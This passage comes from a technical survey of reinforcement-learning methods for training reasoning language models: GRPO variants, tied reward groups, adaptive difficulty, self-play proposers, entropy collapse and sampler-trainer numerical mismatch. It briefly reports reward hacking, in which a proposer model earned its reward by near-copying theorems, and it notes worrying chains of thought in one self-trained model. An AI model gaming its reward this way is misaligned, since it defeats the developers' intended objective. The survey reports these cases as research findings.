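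The original rule also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, but many newer recipes omit it. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty was meant to keep the policy near the replies on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited to such replies. This is too optimistic for checkers that make systematic errors, such as those that Egashira's team tested. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the more practical reason that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway.

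Bay and Yearick found a simple expression for the result of these steps. With rewards of 0 and 1, and leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the first GRPO update from a group is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and each $\bar{s}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right or wrong rollouts. The update moves the policy toward its right rollouts and away from its wrong ones, by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. With eight rollouts, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four are right, 0.433 when two are right, 0.331 when one is, and zero when none or all are.

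### Dr. GRPO

Dividing by $|y_i|$ affects how long the replies become. Suppose two wrong replies have the same advantage, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000. Each token in the longer reply gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. GRPO therefore favors long replies among the wrong ones and short replies among the right ones.

Liu and colleagues removed this term in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each rule. Replies grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. On the tests, Dr. GRPO made wrong replies much shorter with no loss of accuracy. Some of the lengthening that researchers have taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, may therefore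 come from the update rule. Liu and colleagues also found the same length term in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the update proportional to $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. A problem with one success in eight then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. Liu's team call GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy problems a bias, because GRPO no longer maximizes the average success rate $p$. For large groups, it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, in which an extra percentage point counts more than twice as much at a 5% success rate as at 50%.

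That could be an advantage for a developer who cares about hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems with realistic difficulties. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But their simulated policy had a separate number for each problem, so learning on one could not affect the others. The same learning rate also produces larger steps under GRPO, which may explain some of the gap. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes another drawback of Dr. GRPO, a noisier gradient.

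The choice of update rule hardly matters in small experiments. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested several variants by training a model with about a billion weights for 80 steps on GSM8K. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, and the standard rule reached 52.6% in one. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The prompt mattered much more. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt contained three worked examples, but barely changed it when the prompt contained only the question.

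### DAPO

The team behind *DAPO* started from a disappointing result. Plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model. They added five changes one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leave out rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
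| Penalize replies gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token in the group equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups in which all rollouts score the same | 50% |

DAPO's second change raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, to prevent a collapse in the variety of the policy's replies. Under the old limit, where $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops pushing it up. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore mainly holds back rare tokens, including ones that might begin a new approach. The effect of the higher limit compounds over batches. If every batch pushed a token to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 13 batches with the old limit and 10 with the new one.

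Weighting every token equally addresses the problem that Liu's team found. The DAPO team noticed that very long replies often contained gibberish or repetition, which GRPO penalized too weakly.

The largest gain, 8 points, came from replacing tied groups. The order of the changes may have affected each gain, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the changes. The final system also needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's, but that count excludes the rollouts it generated and discarded.

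### One ratio for the whole reply

The reward belongs to a complete reply, but GRPO corrects and clips each token separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this is a mistake. Reweighting old data works by averaging over many samples, and GRPO has only one sample at each position. The token ratios then mostly add noise, which builds up over long replies and can ruin a run. Their rule, GSPO, uses a single ratio per reply:

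$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays very close to 1, and the clipping range has to be much narrower. The team used 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. The GSPO range is less strict than it looks, because a 1,000-token reply reaches 1.0004 only when it has become about 1.5 times as likely as before.

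GSPO was designed with mixture-of-experts models in mind, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. After a single update to Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the subnetworks activated for the same reply were different, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained this model properly only when the team recorded the original choice of subnetworks and reused it. GSPO didn't need this workaround, and it reached higher scores than GRPO with the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

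*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on the same model with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from clipping whole replies rather than from the weighting. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that sharing one ratio across a reply hides differences between tokens, and that tight clipping can slow learning.

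| Rule | Divides by the standard deviation | How it averages tokens | What it clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Within each rollout, then across rollouts | Each token |
| Dr. GRPO | No | Divides by a constant | Each token |
| DAPO | Yes | Over all tokens in the group | Each token, with a higher upper limit |
| GSPO | Yes | Within each rollout, then across rollouts | The whole reply |

No single rule has replaced the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO with a KL penalty, while the Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Papers from 2026 also use different rules. *ACLArena* (2026) trains agents on a sequence of tasks and uses GSPO because token ratios become unstable over long rollouts. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write and answer peer reviews and uses GSPO for mixture-of-experts models. Zeng and colleagues used DAPO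 for their hand-written environments, and the *Aletheia* and *Imitation Game* experiments used GRPO. These are research projects, so they are only weak evidence of what developers of large open models now use.

### When every rollout scores the same

The rollouts in a tied group all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient, though it takes as much computation as any other. With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 99% at a success rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.01. It is equally low for problems the policy almost always solves. Larger groups help, but they take more computation, and at a success rate of 0.01 even 64 rollouts give a mixed group only 47% of the time.

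Bay and Yearick estimated how common ties are in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no gradient. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%, mainly because the model had solved 4% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7% in all of them. They also calculated that bringing the average update to 95% of what a very large group would give takes 11 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 and 69 at 0.05. With a fixed group size, the average update therefore falls further short of its large-group value on hard problems.

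Mixed groups can also give a misleading baseline. If the true success rate is 0.01 and one rollout in eight happens to succeed, the baseline is 0.125, far above the true average. Gupta and Joshi cite work showing that, for this kind of reason, group comparisons systematically underestimate the advantage on hard problems and overestimate it on easy ones.

### Filtering by success rate

The simplest remedy is to measure the policy's success rate before training and remove problems that it always or never solves. A problem with no successes is worth checking before it is removed, because its executed answer may be wrong.

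A filter applied once goes out of date as the policy improves, so DAPO filters during training. It generates rollouts for more problems than it needs, discards the tied groups, and continues until the batch is full. If 44% of groups are tied, it tries about 1.8 problems for each one it keeps. The amount of extra sampling rises as the policy masters the dataset, and in Bay and Yearick's simulation this method needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The DAPO team still found that their run reached the same accuracy sooner with filtering. They explain that a few very long replies often determine how long a batch takes, so extra rollouts needn't add much time.

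Partial credit is another way to break ties. In Zeng and colleagues' sorting environment, the reward for a list of the right length is the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power. A ten-number list with two numbers swapped earns 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is more than a worse attempt earns but far less than the 1 earned by a correct list.

### Raising the difficulty

Filtering can only select from existing problems, but the RLVE environments can generate harder ones because each has a difficulty setting. In the sorting environment, the list has about 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20.

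Every environment starts at level 0. After enough rollouts, by default those from eight problems, the training program checks the policy's accuracy at the highest level in use. If accuracy has reached 90%, the program adds a level. It then draws problems evenly from the top four levels, so adding level 5 removes level 1. Each environment has its own range of levels because level 5 may be much easier in sorting than in Sudoku.

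To test whether this adjustment matters, Zeng's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on either sorting or multiplication, with adaptive or fixed difficulty. With a fixed range of levels 0 to 1, the model soon solved every problem, so the share of useful problems fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard, and the model did worse on the trained task and on 50 unseen environments. The best fixed range was 0 to 20, which was also the range used to test the trained task. Adaptive difficulty matched or beat it without being given the test's range.

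The team then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest level in use ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but consistently gave worse results. This fixed range is not a very strong baseline, because at least eight of its 21 levels were harder than any the adaptive runs had reached. A developer could choose a narrower range, but would have to set it separately for each environment without knowing beforehand which levels the policy will reach.

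Training with RLVE on all 400 environments raised the starting model's average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the compute. The model had already received more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR before either run. The two runs differed in their problems as well as in how they set difficulty, so the comparison shows the combined effect of these changes. The fixed-range experiments are better evidence for adaptive difficulty itself.

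### Training a model to propose problems

A third approach trains a model to write problems at the right level of difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the executed answer. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

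The solver gets a reward for a right answer. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. A problem solved once in eight attempts gives the proposer 0.875, and one solved four times gives 0.5.

Training on self-made coding problems, with no human-written problems after pre-training, raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-weight Qwen models by 10.9 points and, for the one specialized in code, 15.2 points. Code models trained with ordinary RLVR gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao's team also reported that a Llama model trained on self-made problems occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, so developers can't assume that this training is harmless.

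The proposer's reward favors nearly impossible problems, although the GRPO update is largest when the solver succeeds on half its attempts. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) therefore tried a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, but validation accuracy fell by 2%. A problem's difficulty evidently doesn't determine how much the solver learns from it.

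*CompassPlay* (2026) starts from the same observation, that two equally difficult problems can teach different things. Its reward compares two gradients. The first, $g$, is the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the proposed problem. The second, $g_{\text{ref}}$, is the gradient on a set of reference problems that represent what the developer wants the model to learn. The proposer earns the cosine of the angle between them:

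$$r = \frac{\langle g,\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

A value of 1 means a small training step on the new problem would move the weights in the best direction for the reference problems, and a negative value means the step would make the model worse at them. The solver must still succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Estimating the benefit this way takes much less compute than measuring it by training a copy of the solver on each group of proposed problems. In one comparison, 200 steps with the gradient reward took 95 GPU hours, while 20 steps with trained copies took 109.

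The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with 32 solved MATH problems as the reference set. The table gives average accuracy on three coding tests and five mathematics tests.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Reward for the solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's proposer reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

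Most of the improvement came from training the solver on problems the model wrote without any reward for writing them. Adding Absolute Zero's proposer reward did not raise the mathematics score further, though the solver-only score is from a single run. CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher than Absolute Zero on coding and 2.65 points higher on mathematics. The coding gain is fairly convincing, but the mathematics gain could be partly luck, because CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.87 points across three runs. CompassPlay also used reference problems from mathematics, which gave it information that Absolute Zero lacked.

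Training can also exploit the proposer's reward. In a second experiment, on proving theorems in the formal language Lean, the proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that theorem supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the proposal differed from the original suppressed the copying. With this correction, the method proved as many theorems as a difficulty-based reward in 40% fewer GPU hours, though each was run only once. Loong's generator is also given seed problems when it writes new ones, so training it with a similar reward would require the same safeguard.

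## Keeping training stable

Training can fail even when every reward is correct. The reward may climb for hundreds of steps and then stall or drop to almost zero. This may happen because the policy's replies have become too similar, numerical errors have distorted the updates, or the replies have become too long for the length limit. A plot of the reward alone rarely shows which of these is the cause, so the training program has to log other quantities.

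### Loss of variety

If the policy writes nearly the same reply eight times, the rewards tie and it learns nothing from the group. Researchers track this risk with entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At position $t$ in a reply, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Training logs usually show the average over all the tokens in a batch.

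Entropy tends to fall early and fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models Cui and colleagues studied had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. A simple formula described the relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$:

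$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the formula predicts a maximum performance of $b - a$. On this account, the policy improves by losing entropy and stops improving when its entropy reaches zero.

Entropy falls when an update raises the probability of a token that was already likely, and rises when an update favors a rare one. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likelier token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rarer one to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. In Cui's experiments, the updates mostly favored tokens that were already likely, so entropy kept falling. Chae and colleagues saw a similar fall in a model that trained on problems it had written. Entropy stayed higher when they stopped training the model to write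 problems.

Cui's team proposed adding a KL penalty only to the tokens that reduce entropy most. *Recipe: Entropy Mechanism* (2025), a page in the documentation for the training library verl, reports that adding this penalty to plain GRPO raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

### When low entropy is harmless

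Later work has weakened the idea that entropy must fall for performance to improve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that applied only when entropy was below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then hovered around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. The correlation between entropy and accuracy during training was −0.89 on the programming test LiveCodeBench but 0.63 on a test of instruction following.

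*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six update rules on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights. One rule drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH-500 problems. Ranking the rules by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by entropy, but each setting had only one run, so small differences between the rules mean little.

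Average entropy is hard to interpret because it combines right and wrong replies. Yu, Li and Wu found higher entropy in the wrong replies than in the right ones for all 12 trained models. If the entropy is 0.2 for right replies and 0.5 for wrong ones, and the success rate rises from 30% to 80%, the average falls from 0.41 to 0.26. It falls because there are fewer wrong replies, even though neither group has become less varied.

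It would be more worrying if the policy forgot alternative ways of solving a problem. To measure this, Yu, Li and Wu sort the correct, validly reasoned replies by solution method and calculate an effective number of methods:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q(z)\log q(z)\Big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the share of these replies that use method $z$. Three equally common methods give $N = 3$, but if one accounts for 90% and the others for 5% each, $N$ is about 1.5. Every trained model for which they could report this number had lost some variety. The models that kept more also tended to solve more problems at least once in many attempts, though the researchers call this link exploratory.

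*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to rely on entropy. Two of its runs had almost identical entropy at every step, but the one with the larger batch did much better on outside tests. A developer should therefore act on falling entropy only if validation accuracy has also stalled or more groups have tied rewards than before.

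### Restoring variety

The clipping limits are the easiest thing to change. Jin's team found that raising GRPO's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, as DAPO does, prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 caused the worst collapse of all the settings they tried, because updates could then reduce the probability of unlikely tokens further. Raising it to 0.88 helped. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that entropy rose when the upper limit was removed entirely and fell when the lower one was.

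An entropy bonus is harder to set, because a bonus that is too small does nothing and one that is too large makes entropy rise quickly. Jin's team used an adaptive bonus. At each step, its size increases by a fixed amount if entropy is below a chosen threshold and decreases by the same amount otherwise. The bonus is applied only when entropy is below the threshold.

More varied problems also help preserve entropy. About 600 problems were enough for Jin's model to perform comparably to one trained on 17,000, but smaller and more uniform datasets generally left the model with less entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, often fails to prevent entropy from collapsing.

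Entropy can be too high as well as too low. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide based on training logs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. In a later version, entropy exploded instead, which the guide associates with incoherent output. Healthy levels differ between models, so the change in entropy since the start of a run is more informative than its absolute value.

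### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Most training systems run the policy in two programs. A sampler, such as vLLM, generates the rollouts quickly, and a trainer computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic in different orders, which can change the result because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 1)$ gives 0, because $-10^8 + 1$ is rounded to $-10^8$. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the rollouts are never quite on-policy.

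These differences can compound over a long reply. If the trainer's probability is 1.001 times the sampler's at every token, the ratio for a reply of 4,000 tokens is $1.001^{4000}$, or about 55. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so if each token's ratio were equally likely to be 0.1% above or below 1, the ratio for the whole reply would typically be within about 7% of 1. The dangerous errors are those that are consistent and those that are occasional but large.

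*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can ruin a run by itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with either vLLM or VeXact, a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly, and changed nothing else. With vLLM, the training reward began to decline after step 280 and fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

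They also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights using GRPO. GRPO's probability ratio needs the probability each token had when the policy generated it, which either the trainer or the sampler can supply. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Without it, when the trainer recalculated these probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. When the sampler supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4.

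Using the sampler's probabilities corrects the ratio's denominator, but the trainer still computes the gradient, so an update that improves the trainer's version of the policy may not improve the sampler's. In a test over the first ten steps of training, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when using VeXact.

The usual warning sign, the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, can fail here. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities, this average stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. It is better to compare the two programs' log-probabilities for the same tokens directly, and to record the largest difference as well as the average. In one of these runs the average difference was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, so one program gave those tokens about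 2.7 times the probability the other did.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable to mismatches between the sampler and the trainer because a tiny difference can send a token through different subnetworks, or experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rounding explained most of the small differences in such a model, while the use of different experts greatly amplified the large ones. The trainer can avoid this by reusing the sampler's choice of experts, but the system must then record every choice.

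### Correcting the mismatch

The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with both programs using the weights that generated the rollout. As *QaRL* (2026) points out, this is separate from GRPO's own ratio, which compares the policy before and after an update.

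The exact correction can be very noisy because a few tokens have enormous ratios. Truncation replaces $k_t$ with $\min(k_t, C)$ for some cap $C$, which reduces the noise but adds a small bias. Masking drops tokens with extreme ratios. Sequence-level methods truncate or mask using the product of the ratios over a whole reply. This accounts for how the ratios compound across tokens, but the product is more likely to take extreme values.

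Yu, Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed cap affects the wrong tokens. Suppose the trainer considers the odds of a token three times as high as the sampler does. If the trainer's probability is 0.5, $k_t$ is 2, but if it is 0.99, $k_t$ is only 1.02. The disagreement is equally large in both cases, yet a fixed cap mostly affects tokens about which the model is unsure. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, uses a cap that depends on the trainer's probability $p_t$:

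$$\min\big(k_t,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p_t)\big)$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.23 for one with probability 0.9. In practice, they also keep the cap far enough above 1 that rounding errors don't trigger it.

They compared the corrections on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three runs.

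| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap on each token | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed cap on the whole reply | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Drop tokens outside a fixed range | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated cap scored highest on all three models, but it beat dropping extreme tokens by less than a point each time, about the size of the variation between runs. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 had a much larger effect, reducing Qwen1.5-MoE's average to 8.9%, well below the 28.9% it scored before training.

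Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch at its source. Khatri's team used 32-bit numbers in both programs to compute the model's final layer, which produces the token probabilities. This raised the estimated maximum success rate on their validation problems from 0.52 to 0.61. It made little difference once they had also adopted a more robust update rule and other changes, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Changing the 16-bit format is less promising. In Yu and Zhao's experiments, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 31.0% both with no correction and after switching from the usual BF16 to FP16, which keeps more digits.

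Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch also depends on how training proceeds. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the difference between the two programs grew sharply at about step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. Most of the corrections they tried delayed the collapse, but only a cap on each token's ratio prevented it. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth of its original value suppressed the mismatch but slowed early progress. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights to regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects, but they haven't shown this directly.

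### Stale rollouts

In the simplest system, the trainer waits for the sampler to finish a batch, and the sampler then waits for the new weights. Since a few rollouts are much longer than the rest, many processors sit idle until the last rollout is finished. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating and training at the same time. Khatri's team typically used 64 GPUs to generate rollouts and 16 to train. As a result of this overlap, the trainer learns from rollouts generated by slightly older versions of the policy.

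One study compared two ways to coordinate the sampler, which generates replies, with the trainer, which updates the policy. In the older method, the sampler generates a large batch and the trainer makes several updates from it. In PipelineRL, the sampler receives new weights after every update and uses them even for replies it has already begun, so one reply may come from several versions of the policy. The trainer pauses if it gets too many steps ahead of the sampler. Both methods reached a similar level of performance, but PipelineRL used much less compute. Limits of four and eight steps worked equally well, so a limit of eight is a reasonable starting point for a similar system.

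Reusing old rollouts too often can lead to overfitting. Jin's team made one, two or four updates from each batch. More updates raised the training reward, but accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than a point, and when the models had 64 attempts at each problem, they solved fewer problems at least once. Entropy also changed faster with more updates, whether it was falling or rising.

The update rule affects how well training works with old data. GRPO's clipping can remove a token from the update, but a rule called CISPO only caps the token's weight, so every token still contributes. Khatri's team found that CISPO worked about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, while the best performance DAPO could reach depended on its upper clipping limit. GSPO did nearly as well as CISPO, but some of its runs suddenly failed. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the failure in the 8-billion-weight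 model but not in a larger one.

### Runaway length

Replies often get longer as the policy learns to reason, and some reach the length limit before giving an answer. Leaving these replies out of the update shrinks the batch and makes the update noisier.

In Khatri's runs, training usually became unstable when the length limit cut off 10–15% of replies, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In the stable runs of the 8-billion-weight model, fewer than 5% of replies were cut off for over 90% of training.

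In one of Yu, Li and Wu's runs, their 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Replies grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout failed, so most groups gave the policy no signal that could have reversed the change. Logging how many replies contained a boxed answer would have revealed the failure, which entropy would not have explained.

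A sudden increase in length can also precede a collapse by many steps. In Zhang's runs, the average reply grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, some 200 steps before the smaller model collapsed. Zhang's team proved that, under certain assumptions, the gradient error from the mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the reply's length. Tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold, although the actual error may grow less.

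One remedy is to multiply the number of steps before the surge by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This kept training stable for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A schedule based on passes through the dataset would be less reliable, because a run on a quarter of the data collapsed no sooner than a run on all of it.

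Another way to control length is to interrupt the model. Khatri's team inserted, at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, a sentence telling the model that its time was up and that it should give a final answer. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty brought no improvement. Allowing longer replies can still be worthwhile, since raising the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but increased the estimated ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645.

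### When to use a KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, which can also keep it from learning. For rewards of 0 and 1, a standard result gives the success rate of the best possible policy under the penalty:

$$p^* = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model's success rate on the problem and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.2$, a problem that the starting model solves half the time can reach 99%, but one that it solves 1% of the time can reach only 60%. Halving $\beta$ raises that 60% to more than 99%. The penalty therefore limits success most on hard problems, though a weak penalty may have little effect even on those.

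Evidence suggests that training on correct rewards doesn't need this penalty to remain stable. Khatri's team omitted it and trained for 100,000 GPU-hours without a collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* also omits it, citing evidence that the penalty's effect on reasoning is often negligible or harmful. Other researchers, however, credit it with preserving entropy and stabilizing training. The earlier ProRL project trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours using the penalty, entropy controls and occasional resets of the policy. Because it combined these measures, it is hard to know how much the penalty contributed.

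A targeted penalty can limit the damage to learning. Cui's version applies only to the tokens that reduce entropy most, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes a similar one for low-entropy tokens. The general penalty is more useful when the checker is reliable only on replies like the starting model's, or when tests show that the policy is losing other abilities. Logging the divergence from the starting model is useful even without penalizing it.

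### Predicting a long run

Short experiments can favor the wrong recipe. To compare recipes more fairly, Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with compute. They measured the success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set and fitted this curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $R_C$ is the rate after $C$ GPU-hours, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the standard recipe, the fit gave $A = 0.61$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$. With these values, the policy achieves about 90% of its possible gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

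In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pre-training, fitted to the same data implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model's success rate leveled off at around 0.65.

Early results can mislead when comparing batch sizes. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts raised the estimated ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but the larger batch needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain. Smaller batches stopped improving on outside tests while their validation scores were still rising. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the smaller model's training compute.

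Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so smaller differences between recipes mean little. The method also assumes stable training. The fitted curve can only level off, so it can't predict a collapse like the one in Khatri's GRPO run, which became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The curves describe performance on new problems from the same collection, mostly in mathematics, so a good fit doesn't guarantee equal progress on other kinds of problems.

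### What to log

The thresholds below come from a few models and are only starting points. Frequent checkpoints make it possible to restart from a point before training became unstable.

| What to log | Pattern | What it suggests | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, tied groups and validation accuracy | Entropy falls while accuracy rises | Normal learning | Change nothing |
| Entropy, tied groups and validation accuracy | Entropy falls, ties increase and accuracy stalls | Loss of variety, if the ties aren't due to problems that are too easy or too hard | Raise the upper clipping limit, then try an adaptive entropy bonus |
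| Entropy and a sample of replies | Entropy keeps rising and replies become incoherent | Too much randomness | Reduce the entropy bonus or the upper clipping limit |
| Average and largest difference between the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities | The difference grows as the reward falls | Numerical mismatch | Use 32-bit numbers in the final layer, then cap or drop extreme token ratios |
| Choice of experts in both programs | Frequent disagreement | Mismatch in expert routing | Reuse the sampler's choices in the trainer |
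| Age of rollouts, training reward and validation accuracy | Training reward rises but validation accuracy doesn't | Overuse of old rollouts, or overfitting to a small dataset | Make fewer updates per batch and limit the delay |
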